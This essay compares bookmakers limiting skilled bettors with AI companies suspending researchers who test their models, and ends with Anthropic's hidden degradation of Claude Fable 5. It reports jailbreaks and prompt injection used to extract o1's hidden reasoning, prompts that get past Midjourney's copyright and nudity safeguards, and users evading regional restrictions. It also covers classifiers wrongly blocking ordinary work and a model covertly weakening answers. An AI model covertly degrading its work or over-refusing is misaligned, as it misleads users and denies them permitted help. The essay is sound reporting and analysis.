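If a customer asks for A$400 on a greyhound at 5.00, the bookmaker must take A$250. It may refuse the other A$150, but it may no longer reject the whole bet for exceeding the limit. If the dog's true chance of winning is 22%, the customer's expected profit on the A$250 is A$25 (0.22 × 5.00 − 1 = 10%). That is small for a professional, but far more than the customer could expect to make under a stake factor that allows a bet of only a dollar or two.

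The bookmaker can still protect itself by changing its odds, because it only has to accept bets at the odds it displays. After one expert has bet at 5.00, it can offer everyone 4.50. In New South Wales, it can't offer the expert worse odds than other customers. Racing NSW's *Minimum Bet Limits* reinforced the requirement for a single set of public odds after eight months of investigations and complaints. Without that requirement, a bookmaker could accept the minimum bet but offer a skilled customer odds too poor to be worth taking. Queensland also requires bookmakers to publish odds for the main meetings by 10 a.m. on race day, so that they can't avoid experts by waiting until the market has settled.

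The exceptions deal mostly with coordinated and automated betting. Under Racing NSW's *Race Field Standard Conditions 5.7 (d) (9)* (2017), a bookmaker may refuse systematic identical bets from connected people or from one internet address. It may also refuse bets because of unauthorized scraping (automatic copying of odds) from its website. If the bookmaker reasonably suspects that a customer is using a robot, it may require that person to bet by telephone. Racing NSW decides whether the bookmaker's reason fits the list, which does not include winning. The exceptions could still apply to some honest bettors, such as two friends who use the same internet connection and follow the same tips.

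It is unclear how the minimum bets have affected odds or the number of skilled customers. The complaints in New South Wales show that the rule needed enforcement, but they don't show how much skilled customers gained from it. Gouker, the consultant to the Massachusetts regulator, doubted that the approach would solve the problem. According to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Minutes 9.30.25* (2025), he expected bookmakers to react in ways that might make the product worse for recreational bettors.

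### Massachusetts: a duty to explain

The Massachusetts regulator began its inquiry in spring 2024, and at first the bookmakers were reluctant to discuss their limits in public. *Massachusetts Gaming Commission Signals Intent to Regulate Sports Wagering Limits* (Block, 2024) described the commissioners' frustration at an August meeting. CBS Sports' *Massachusetts regulators probe sportsbooks limiting expert bettors* reported that executives from five large bookmakers later appeared at a hearing.

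The regulator collected the data on stake factors and closing lines, and also asked bookmakers whether they used artificial intelligence to set limits, how they told customers about the limits, and whether a customer's limits could ever be lifted. The bookmakers answered voluntarily, on a promise of confidentiality. The regulator published its overall findings but not the underlying records.

Bookmakers argued that they limit few people. They also object to particular ways of betting, and some of the reasons Gouker lists have little to do with predicting results. One is arbitrage, betting on opposite outcomes at different bookmakers to lock in a profit. Another is courtsiding, in which someone at the venue bets on what has just happened before the bookmaker's data feed catches up. The bookmaker learns nothing useful about either team from a courtsider's bet. Refusing such bets is easier to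 defend than refusing bets from someone who has studied the teams.

In September 2025, staff at the Massachusetts Gaming Commission presented options that went well beyond notice. Bookmakers might have to review every limited customer by hand every six months, or state in their apps that certain behavior could lead to limits. Staff also proposed research into a cap on the share of customers a bookmaker may limit, and into "proportionate limits", under which a bookmaker could raise its best customers' limits above the default only by as much as it cut its worst customers' limits below it. If the default were 100 and the lowest limit were 1, the highest could be 199, so even VIPs could bet no more than about twice the default. A bookmaker that raised its lowest limit from 1 to 50 would have to cut its VIPs' maximum from 199 to 150, which would give it a reason to keep at least one customer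 on a very low limit.

The Massachusetts Gaming Commission adopted a clause, which appears in its *205 CMR 238.30 Redline*, requiring bookmakers to have procedures for "timely notice" of limits, with a specific explanation and a list of the markets affected. The clause sets no minimum size for the limits it covers, and it leaves bookmakers free to limit whomever they choose, as Dorson (2025) pointed out when the draft went out for comment.

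The commissioners unanimously approved the rule in February 2026, along with detailed guidance. Edelstein (2026), in *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You’ll Now Know Why*, reported that bookmakers have 48 hours to send the notice and must send another each time they lower the limit, so a customer cut from $75 to $50 and then to $25 should receive two. Bookmakers also had to notify customers they had limited years earlier and those whose limits originated in another state. They must keep the notices for the regulator to audit. One company had suggested telling customers that a limit was "due to a business decision", which Commissioner Paul Brodeur called "kind of offensive".

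The first notices went out on June 1, and many were vague. DraftKings told one customer that it had observed activity "indicative of targeting perceived market inefficiency". In *Bettors In Massachusetts Start Getting Letters On Why They’re Limited*, Edelstein (2026) concluded that the company was using a template, because another customer's letter contained the same typing error. The Fanatics notices quoted in Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain* were somewhat clearer, linking customers to "a network of restricted users" and possible arbitrage. But a customer who had never heard of the other users still wouldn't know what had connected them. The notices did at least confirm that bookmakers were limiting people for finding weak prices, which customers previously had to infer.

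The rule also leaves a gap for account closures. Blockport's *Massachusetts requires sportsbooks to disclose betting limits* reports that several customers said bookmakers had closed their accounts instead of sending notice of a limit. A spokesperson for the regulator replied that the rule was not written with closures in mind. These reports come from the customers themselves and don't show how often this happens. But if bookmakers have to explain a reduced limit and not a closure, a bookmaker that wants to avoid giving an explanation has a reason to close the account, even though that is the harsher penalty.

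By November, the regulator was examining the first known compliance lapse. Mullan (2026), in *Massachusetts Reviews Fanatics, BetMGM Compliance Lapses*, reported a staff memo alleging that Fanatics had failed to notify 132 customers of limits between July 29 and September 7, or about three a day. The regulator had not announced a penalty, and the memo did not include the company's explanation.

### Card counters in New Jersey

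Casinos had a similar dispute decades earlier. In blackjack, a deck with many high cards left favors the player. A card counter tracks the cards already dealt, betting little when the remaining ones favor the casino and much more when they favor the player. Card counting uses only information that everyone at the table can see.

In January 1979, Resorts International Hotel in Atlantic City barred Ken Uston, a well-known card counter, from its blackjack tables for counting cards. The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in his favor in *Uston v. Resorts International Hotel* (1982), because the state's Casino Control Act gave the Casino Control Commission exclusive authority over the rules of casino games. The commission had made no rule against card counters, so a casino could not exclude them on its own authority.

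The casino also claimed a common-law right to exclude anyone it wished. The court rejected this too, reasoning that owners who open their property to the public may not turn people away unreasonably, although they may remove someone who is disruptive or threatens security. It did not decide whether the Casino Control Commission could ban card counters, and it kept Uston's exclusion in place for another 90 days so that the commission could consider new rules.

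The regulator let casinos use countermeasures instead. They could shuffle early, which makes the count useless; play with more decks, which makes it less valuable; or lower the maximum bet. A lower maximum can remove nearly all of a counter's profit. In an invented example, a counter bets $10 on each of 80 hands with a 0.5% disadvantage and $200 on each of 20 hands with a 1% advantage. The counter expects to lose $4 on the small bets and gain $40 on the large ones, for an expected profit of $36. If the casino caps bets at $25, the expected gain on the good hands falls to $5 and the total expected profit to $1.

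Uston's right to play did not include a right to bet enough to make playing worthwhile. The Australian rules are more useful to a skilled customer because they guarantee an amount as well as access. Casinos do tend to be more open than bookmakers about limiting customers. Gouker told the Massachusetts commissioners that most card counters whom casinos limit learn the reason.

### Who pays for a duty to serve

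The operators' main objection to a duty to serve is that other customers would pay for it. A bookmaker that must accept bets it expects to lose can recover the money by offering everyone worse odds, cutting promotions or dropping the markets where it makes the most mistakes. Gouker cited Illinois, where bookmakers responded to a tax on each bet with changes that applied only in that state. He thought a low compulsory minimum was feasible but would still have some of these side effects. The comparison with Illinois is rough, because a tax on each bet raises the cost of serving all customers, while a compulsory minimum mainly raises the cost of serving skilled ones.

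The size of the effect depends on how much skilled customers would bet. Suppose casual customers stake £100 million a year and lose 5% of it. If a new duty to take bets lets experts stake £2 million and win 5% of that, the bookmaker loses £100,000. It could recover this by raising casual customers' losses from 5% to 5.1%, assuming they continued to bet as much. If the experts staked £20 million, the figure would have to rise to 6%, which some people would notice.

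Massachusetts bookmakers had limited fewer than one account in 100, but losses to experts could still be large, because experts may want to bet hundreds of times as much as a casual customer. A cap like Queensland's answers much of this objection. It limits the loss on any one bet, and the bookmaker can use that bet to correct its odds before others exploit the same mistake. The objection is stronger for obscure markets, where few casual customers bet and corrected odds earn the bookmaker little. The Australian rules cover racing, which attracts plenty of casual money, so their survival since 2014 is only weak evidence that a minimum would work for bets on something like a college player's rebounds.

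### Notice, reasons, minimum service and published data

Requiring notice is the least burdensome of the four remedies. A customer who knows about a limit can go to another bookmaker, and a researcher such as Kaunitz can tell when an experiment has stopped being a fair test. But the requirement has to cover every kind of restriction, or companies can switch to one it leaves out.

Telling customers why they were restricted helps them correct mistakes. Someone wrongly linked to a betting network, for example, may be able to show that the suspicious account belongs to a housemate. But reasons can also help people evade detection, and the risk depends on what the bookmaker detected. A customer caught through a shared device can buy another, whereas one who beats the closing line too often can hide it only by accepting worse prices. A regulator could therefore require full reasons for limits based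 on skill and allow less detail about links between accounts. AI companies face the same problem when they explain a suspension.

Minimum service is the only remedy that requires a company to serve customers it would rather refuse. It needs a stated amount, a price open to everyone and a list of exceptions that someone other than the company interprets.

Published data can reveal patterns that no individual notice would. If a bookmaker gave arbitrage as the reason in most of its notices but mainly limited people who beat the closing line, only someone with both the notices and the betting records could spot the discrepancy. The Massachusetts regulator can make that comparison because it can audit the notices and has already collected closing-line records. Outsiders can't, because the regulator promised to keep those records confidential.

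## Researchers whose AI accounts were warned or suspended

AI companies have warned or suspended several people who were openly testing their models, in one case on the day the tester published a finding. Most of the public information about these cases comes from the users. Some of the companies never publicly explained their decisions, so outsiders can't rule out that the companies had seen something the users left out.

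### Midjourney and the copied films

In December 2023 Reid Southen, a concept artist who has worked on films such as *The Hunger Games*, tried a new version of the image generator Midjourney. He found that short written prompts about a film could produce near-copies of its frames, and he posted examples on X. The next day Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, reported that Midjourney had revoked Southen's access and wiped his history on the day he posted them.

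Marcus and Southen then tested together whether a customer could get copyrighted material without asking for it. *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* describes prompts that named no film or character but still produced Darth Vader and the Mandalorian. The single word "screencap" produced images that closely resembled film frames. In two weeks they found hundreds of recognizable characters, which suggests that an ordinary customer could infringe a copyright without knowing it.

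Southen needed four accounts to finish the work. Midjourney banned the first, then banned the second when he reported more results. He opened two more, and Midjourney banned those too. It did not refund his subscriptions.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites the case as a suspension "without warning, justification, or an opportunity to appeal". Southen is one of the paper's 23 authors, so it does not independently confirm his account. He and Marcus inferred that Midjourney wanted to suppress their findings. The timing of the first two bans fits that, but it would also fit Midjourney banning him for producing copies of protected images, which his posts revealed when artists were already suing the company. Most AI companies would also have grounds to close new accounts opened after a ban, whatever the customer was doing.

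Just before Christmas, Midjourney apparently added a clause to its terms that forbids using the service "to try to violate the intellectual property rights of others", under threat of legal action or a permanent ban. Marcus and Southen objected that this could rule out red teaming. Their reading is plausible, because someone who types "screencap" to check whether Midjourney will produce a copy is in a sense trying to produce one, even if they want the company to fix the problem.

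Southen continued the study despite the bans, but they cost him money and he lost his record of earlier work. A university researcher who needed an ethics board's approval might well have stopped after the first ban.

Other Midjourney users have described similar penalties. Tim Boucher says the company banned him after a news site, The Debrief, reported on gaps he had exposed in Midjourney's controls on nude images, and he presumes the article was the cause. The Daily Dot reported that Midjourney removed the account of someone who had made realistic pictures of politicians cheating on their wives, for a series about how AI would help blackmailers. The user wanted to show that creative or repeated prompts could get around the safeguards. This ban is easier to defend than Southen's, because a fake picture of a real person having an affair can hurt that person as soon as somebody reposts it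 without the explanation, whereas Southen's copies of film stills did little harm.

### Warnings about o1's hidden reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, models that reason in writing before they answer. The company hid the raw reasoning, and some users tried to extract it with jailbreaks and prompt injection, which means giving the model instructions meant to override its developer's. OpenAI emailed users, telling them to "halt this activity". Landymore, a writer for the technology site Futurism, quoted the email's warning that further violations could lead to "loss of access to GPT-4o with Reasoning", OpenAI's internal name for o1.

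80 Level's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models* names several people who received OpenAI's warning email. Marco Figueroa of Mozilla wrote that he had been too absorbed in red teaming to notice the email for a day. He said his jailbreaks had put him "on the get banned list", and protested that he was "researching for good". Other recipients seem to have done much less. An X user called Thebes said she received the email after using the words "reasoning trace" in a prompt. Riley Goodside of the training-data company Scale AI and another user, Lukas Bogacz, reported the same trigger. Dyusha Gritsevskiy had written "internal reasoning".

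The system correctly detected that Figueroa was jailbreaking the model, but not why he was doing it. If the other four were right about what triggered their warnings, OpenAI was warning people for using a phrase, and someone who only asked how the model had reached its answer could have received the same threat. They couldn't see the classifier and had to guess the cause from what they had last typed, but their guesses are more convincing because all four blamed similar wording. 80 Level reported only warnings, with no sign that any of the five lost access.

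OpenAI's stated reasons for hiding the model's chain of thought, or written reasoning, were user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring it. Monitoring is a safety reason. If a company trains a model to make its reasoning presentable to customers, the model may learn to leave out the parts that would alarm them, and the company loses a way of spotting bad behavior. Competitive advantage is a commercial reason, since a rival could train its own model on the reasoning, a practice called distillation.

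These are fair reasons to hide the text. They also give OpenAI some reason to act against people who try to extract it, because an unenforced ban would protect very little. But they don't justify threatening someone over two words in a prompt. OpenAI acknowledged that its decision "has disadvantages". One is that safety researchers can't check whether a model's answer follows from its reasoning if they can't read the reasoning.

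### Two "Cyber Abuse" bans at OpenAI

In 2026, a doctoral candidate who studies the security of language models posted on OpenAI's user forum about a more severe penalty. In *Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error*, the student says that academic prompts, run in an isolated test environment, set off an automated flag for "Cyber Abuse". The research concerned changes in model behavior, including ways to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI deactivated the account, and the student lost access to the API, prepaid credits and more than two years of conversations, some of which were research data. The student then received an automated message saying the decision was final.

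Hours later the student reached a member of OpenAI's trust and safety staff, who reviewed the case and replied, "We have determined that we incorrectly issued a warning on your account", but the account stayed locked. Further emails went unanswered, and a second appeal had been pending for days when the student posted.

The student blamed a software fault in which the automatic final decision overrode the human one, which is a reasonable guess. OpenAI may instead have treated the warning and the deactivation as separate decisions and withdrawn only the warning. According to OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, the company typically issues a warning when activity "raises concerns regarding policy compliance", a lower bar than most people would expect for closing an account. If OpenAI had separate grounds for the closure, the student did not know them.

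The forum user tanwe, who has no connection to AI research, reported a ban under the same label in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*. The user describes working as a recruiter in cybersecurity and pasting candidates' résumés into ChatGPT to screen them. The résumés contained phrases such as "exploit development" because the candidates had done such work for clients who authorized it. OpenAI rejected the recruiter's appeal and said it would consider no further appeals. The recruiter had seen other users quote an identical sentence from their own rejections and concluded that no human had read the appeal. The wording alone doesn't prove this, because a company can use a standard letter after a proper review.

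In each thread, a staff member replied, moved the case to a private support ticket and closed the discussion. The replies show that OpenAI looked at both cases again, but not what the users had typed, and both threads end before any outcome is reported. The email that the student quoted would be good evidence of a mistake, but the student's post is the only source for it.

### Biologists who hid where they were

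Southen and Figueroa tested models under their own names and published what they found. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five investigations of biologists who instead used American servers, resellers or newly invented identities to reach Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. These cases show why a company might ban a researcher without proof of bad intent. Anthropic banned accounts in May 2026, but wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm".

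The first investigation began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, in ways that affect how well it spreads and evades the immune system. They presented the project as civilian research but planned to carry it out at a military institute. Anthropic then found that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists. The platform's developers had disguised its location and set it up to send a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse.

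Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work can help health authorities recognize a dangerous strain early, but it can also produce one, which a laboratory accident could release even if everyone involved meant well. Anthropic's classifiers kept the researcher on the company's weakest models, which Anthropic estimated gave mainly clerical help.

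The two investigations of toxins were more ambiguous. One scientist cataloged venom molecules to develop painkillers and other drugs, though some of the molecules could also lead to paralyzing agents. The other redesigned toxins for a national research program and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this work through because the company designed it to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic said it banned the users for evading its regional restrictions, which a company can prove without proving intent.

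Anthropic argues it couldn't have judged these people by their requests alone, since a competent weapons scientist would give an innocent reason. The scientists might not even know the purpose of their work. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the secret Soviet weapons program, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. With pathogens that could start a pandemic, waiting for proof of intent could mean acting too late.

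The scientists' concealment does not necessarily show that they intended harm. A biologist in an unsupported country has no honest way to open an account, and may disguise their location simply to use Claude. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Asking for vague descriptions of a toxin is more suspicious, but a scientist in a confidential national program might do that too. Anthropic withheld the names, countries and techniques, partly to protect the scientists, so nobody outside the company can check its interpretation or hear the scientists' own explanations.

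The bans had a limited effect. The operator of the chikungunya platform was back within days, and the virus research continued. Anthropic concluded that it should offer the most capable biology tools only through vetted access. That would help an openly employed scientist in a supported country, but not one in a country that Anthropic excludes.

The same publication gives a reason not to take a researcher's credentials at face value. Anthropic describes an attacker, suspected of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker was also extorting. A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a security flaw, and many honest researchers would cite one as proof of good faith. If the claim is true, a reviewer who relied on that proof would have cleared this attacker too.

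### 11.4 million bans and 42,000 reversals

Neither individual stories nor the published totals show how often companies ban accounts wrongly. Anthropic (2026) reported in July that it had banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and 42,000 succeeded.

*Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign page by No AI Lockout, gives much lower figures: 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. They match the figures Anthropic (2026) published in January for the second half of 2025, so they are accurate but out of date. The campaigners also describe the reporting as quarterly, although each set of figures covers six months. They note that OpenAI publishes no comparable table of bans and appeals.

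| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

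Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold, reversals rose about 25-fold, and the success rate of appeals tripled. These totals could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more people, or that its reviewers became better at finding mistakes. The periods may not be fully comparable, because Anthropic's description of the bans changed. Anthropic (2025) tied bans to violations of its usage policy when it published the earliest of these figures in February, and Anthropic (2025) used the same wording in August. The January 2026 edition adds breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions.

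The share of Anthropic's bans that were mistaken may be higher than the 0.37% overturned on appeal (42,000 of 11.4 million), because more than 96% of bans led to no appeal. Some of those users were scammers who had no case or who opened another account. Others may have been innocent people who had little to lose or didn't expect anyone to listen. Reviewers can also wrongly reject appeals.

Two invented scenarios show how little the reversals reveal. Both assume that reviewers never reinstate someone who broke the rules.

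| | Few mistakes | Many mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken bans | 57,000 (0.5% of all bans) | 228,000 (2%) |
| Share of wrongly banned users who appeal | 80% | 30% |
| Share of those appeals that succeed | 92% | 61% |
| Reversals | about 42,000 | about 42,000 |
| Users who remain wrongly banned | about 15,000 | about 186,000 |

The second company makes four times as many mistakes as the first and leaves 12 times as many innocent users without an account, yet both would publish the same number of reversals. Anthropic could estimate the real error rate by taking a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, and giving them to reviewers who don't know the original decision.

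Even a reliable error rate would leave out much of what concerns red teamers. If someone is banned for jailbreaking Claude without permission and a reviewer upholds the ban, the reviewer has applied Anthropic's policy correctly, so the case would not count as an error. The totals also don't separate researchers from spammers, resellers or other users.

### How far one ban reaches

A ban does more damage when the same account also gives access to other services. In November 2026 a developer named Noah posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account, and millions of people saw it. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google disabled the account while Noah was trying to complete the identity check required to use Antigravity, its AI programming tool. Many developers concluded that they could lose their email, photos and stored files by using Google's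 AI.

Google restored the account within a day. It called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and blamed automated systems that look for hijacked accounts. IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as confirming that "automated account security signals, not Antigravity usage" had caused the lockout. Google's public admission makes this the best-documented mistake among these cases, but it involved a developer, not someone testing a model for flaws.

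In a second complaint, Ed Andersen, also a developer, wrote that Google froze his payments account after he tried to pay for fried chicken with his phone. The freeze then stopped his advertising income and suspended his YouTube channel from the program that pays its creators. As the story spread, many people thought Andersen had lost his whole Google account, though he had not said so. He argued that Google should block only the service that has a problem. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, complained that Google could close an account with "No warning. No due process".

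Google replied that when someone breaks the rules for Gemini or Antigravity, its standard practice is to give a warning first and then disable only that service. On December 1 it put part of this into Antigravity's terms. Under the old wording, the penalty could apply to a user's "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts" (Gemini CLI is a related command-line tool). *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026) quotes the new version, under which the penalty applies only to Antigravity, users can appeal, and there is "no impact on your broader Google account". Google also clarified that developers may run Antigravity from within other programming tools, which some had feared would get them suspended.

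This makes the consequences of a violation easier for researchers to predict. Someone who breaks Antigravity's rules during a test now risks losing access to Antigravity, but not to years of email. The promise would not have protected Noah, though, because by Google's account he had not violated Antigravity's terms. A research team that signs in to one account from several countries might still trigger the systems that detect hijacked accounts. Google says it will let more users recover suspended accounts by text message, which should help in such cases.

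Noah also had advantages that most people lack. His post went viral, and an employee of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, publicly promised to fix the problem. Sharma points out that others have only the appeal form. Some developers suggested opening a throwaway Google account before trying new Gemini models. This would protect a researcher's email, but it could also make the researcher look more suspicious. One of the signs Anthropic reported in its bird flu investigation was a private email address with an automatically generated name.

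### Research that nobody attempted

The cases show that companies have suspended people who were testing their models and that automated systems sometimes lock out the wrong person. Many researchers also claim that fear of suspension keeps others from testing at all, but this is harder to prove because studies that were never started leave no record.

The main evidence comes from Longpre and colleagues, who gathered it in informal discussions among themselves and with others who test AI models. They report that losing an account can disrupt all of a researcher's work that depends on the same model. They also report that many researchers wait to see what happens to the first person who tries a method, then stay within the limits that person established. If so, one well-known suspension could influence researchers who were never warned.

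They also describe subtler effects. Some researchers may choose milder subjects, studying attacks that produce offensive text rather than ones that produce disturbing images or make a model misuse software tools. Others find a flaw but tell only a few close contacts, because they don't know how the company will react. Other researchers then can't repeat the work, and the public may learn of the flaw late or never.

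Longpre and colleagues had direct experience of the problem, which makes their account valuable, but they were also campaigning for a remedy. They did not conduct a survey, and they give no figure for how many projects researchers dropped or how many people fear a ban. However, their paper cites more than a dozen studies in which outsiders attacked released AI systems, often with jailbreaks that the companies' terms forbade. Plenty of researchers were evidently willing to risk a ban, or thought the risk was small.

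A survey could narrow the question by asking researchers which projects they had abandoned and why. It would have to include people who had never tested a commercial model, since those most afraid of a ban may be among them, and separate fear of a ban from ordinary obstacles. Researchers often want access to a model's internal workings, which companies that sell access through an account rarely provide. Researchers who switch to a model they can download and run themselves get that access, and no company can suspend them for what they do with it, so the switch alone would not show which reason mattered.

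## The hidden limit on AI research in Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model that would give weaker answers to some requests about building AI. Unlike a suspension, this limit was hidden from the user. The company wanted to avoid speeding up other developers of frontier language models, the most capable models of their time. After an outcry, it apologized on June 10, and by June 11 it was openly switching those requests to an older model instead.

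### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic released the same model in two forms, Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted partners and Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, for the public. Its *System Card* (2026), a 319-page document of test results and safety disclosures for both models, describes these safeguards.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage that caused the outcry, as it read before Anthropic rewrote it. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards for frontier AI development "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful, and it named three methods it might use. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, as Anthropic's response steering does for suspected spam. Steering vectors are numbers that a company adds to the model's internal activity as it runs, to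 push the model toward or away from some behavior. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small part of the model or trains a small add-on, and leaves the rest unchanged.

This limit was partial, like a bookmaker's stake factor. But a bettor can see how much the bookmaker will accept, while a user of Fable 5 would have had to judge from the answer itself whether it had been limited.

Anthropic's examples of the work it meant to limit were pretraining pipelines (the software that feeds huge amounts of text to a new model), the systems that spread training across many computers, and the design of specialized AI chips. It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

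That is negligible for most customers, but for the organizations concerned, the effect depends on how much they used Claude. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic and received all the weakened answers, the limit would have applied to about 30% of their requests; if they sent 1%, to about 3%. Anthropic's estimate doesn't show which is closer, or how many of the affected requests came from people building frontier models.

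### The visible fallback for other subjects

From the start, Fable 5 had visible safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier detected one of these subjects, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

The cybersecurity classifier works in two stages. A probe screens all traffic by monitoring the model's internal activity. Anything suspicious goes to a separate language model, which uses the probe's result to help decide whether to block the conversation. This presumably takes much less computation than having a second language model read everything. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks generated by its automated red teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out by itself, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

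In a test of software exploitation, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. With fallback on, Fable 5 would therefore do the first part of a typical attempt and Opus 4.8 would do the rest.

When a request is flagged in Claude's own apps, it goes to the latest Opus model, and the notice names that model. The API blocks flagged requests by default and returns the reason. Developers can choose automatic fallback to another model instead, and the response then records the switch. Researchers may prefer blocking because it keeps them from mistaking another model's answer for Fable 5's.

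Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions, according to a launch announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Testers are likely to see fallbacks much more often. In about 440 simulated investigations, Anthropic had a version of Opus 4.8 try to get Fable 5 to assist with misuse, and requests fell back in over half of the conversations.

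### The case for hiding the limit

Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers whose systems might be as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It admitted it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit also affects customers who would ignore those terms.

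That argument supports an open limit as well as a hidden one. The case for secrecy is that a hidden limit is harder to probe and can therefore be narrower. If users see a notice whenever a request crosses the line, a developer who wants help with a training system can reword the request, or split it into innocent-looking parts, until the notices stop. To prevent this, the company has to catch near misses too, so more harmless requests trigger the classifier. Without notices, the developer has no quick way to find the line, so the company can let near misses through.

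Suppose a company could achieve the same protection by secretly limiting three requests in 10,000 or openly limiting 30. With secret limits, 27 more users would get the best model's full answer, but the other three would be misled and may build on a bad answer. With open limits, all 30 would know to look for help elsewhere. Whether hidden degradation is acceptable depends largely on how one weighs these harms.

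Secrecy would also have been least effective against the developers Anthropic had most reason to worry about. A large laboratory could detect the limit by giving Fable 5 a few dozen model-training problems with known answers and comparing its performance with that on unrelated problems of similar difficulty. A student with a single question could not run this test. The laboratory would still have to repeat it for each new way of wording a request, which is slower than watching for a notice.

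### What the critics said

The critics learned of the limit from Anthropic's disclosure rather than by noticing a weakened answer. People were sharing the disclosure on social media within hours of the release. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that both researchers who favor open models and AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic objected.

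Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and had recently led work at the research institute AI2, called the policy "anti-science". In an essay for Interconnects, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its cybersecurity and biology filters, even though they seemed oversensitive, because users could see when a filter had acted. He wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user is "categorically misaligned". He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did for the other subjects.

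Lambert suspected that the inconsistency arose because the limit was more about protecting Anthropic's lead than about safety. A section heading in the system card, which refers to the measures as "competitive use safeguards", gives this some support. But Anthropic could have both motives. If it believes that its rivals are less careful, slowing them down serves both its safety goals and its business, and outsiders can't tell from the policy which mattered more.

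Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behavior. His point holds whatever Anthropic's motive was. A company that asks the public to accept restrictions for safety needs people to believe its reasons, and a hidden restriction on competitors makes them harder to believe.

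Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic had restricted everyone but itself. He argued that the company would keep using its best model for frontier research, so the frontier would advance anyway and Anthropic's advantage would grow. Anthropic reported that AI assistance was giving its own work "a meaningful acceleration", though well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. The limit depended on the subject of a request, so a careful outside developer would have received the same weakened help as a reckless one.

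Howard proposed instead that the laboratory with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could (Fortune, 2026). He argued that the frontier then couldn't advance, "by definition", but a close competitor could use the model to build a better one. The rule would address his concern about power by narrowing the gap between laboratories, but it might do little to slow AI development.

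Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, mocked the idea of a model that became "a bit dumb" when medical research involved AI. Most medical research is unlike the work Anthropic listed, but a team that trains a large model on protein data may need much the same software as a team that trains one on text. If Fable 5 had given that team poor advice, the team could not have found out whether the limit was responsible.

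The same doubt could spread to people whom the limit never affected, because users couldn't tell how often it applied to them. Suppose Fable 5 fails 20% of ordinary requests and 50% of limited ones. If three in 10,000 requests are limited, as Anthropic estimates, limited requests would account for fewer than one in 1,000 failures, and an average user who blamed the limit for a failure would nearly always be wrong. For an organization with 30% of its requests limited, they would account for about half of all failures.

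### The apology and its price

On June 10, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologized and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers, which is consistent with the argument that a hidden limit can be narrower. Anthropic did not say how much wider the visible limit would be, and its revised description of the safeguard no longer includes an estimate of the traffic affected.

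Under the new design, flagged requests about frontier AI development openly fall back to Opus 4.8 or are blocked, just like flagged requests about hacking. Anthropic acknowledged that it had favored broad coverage over precision in its classifiers to launch Fable 5 sooner. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined the company a month earlier, had already described the model's safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

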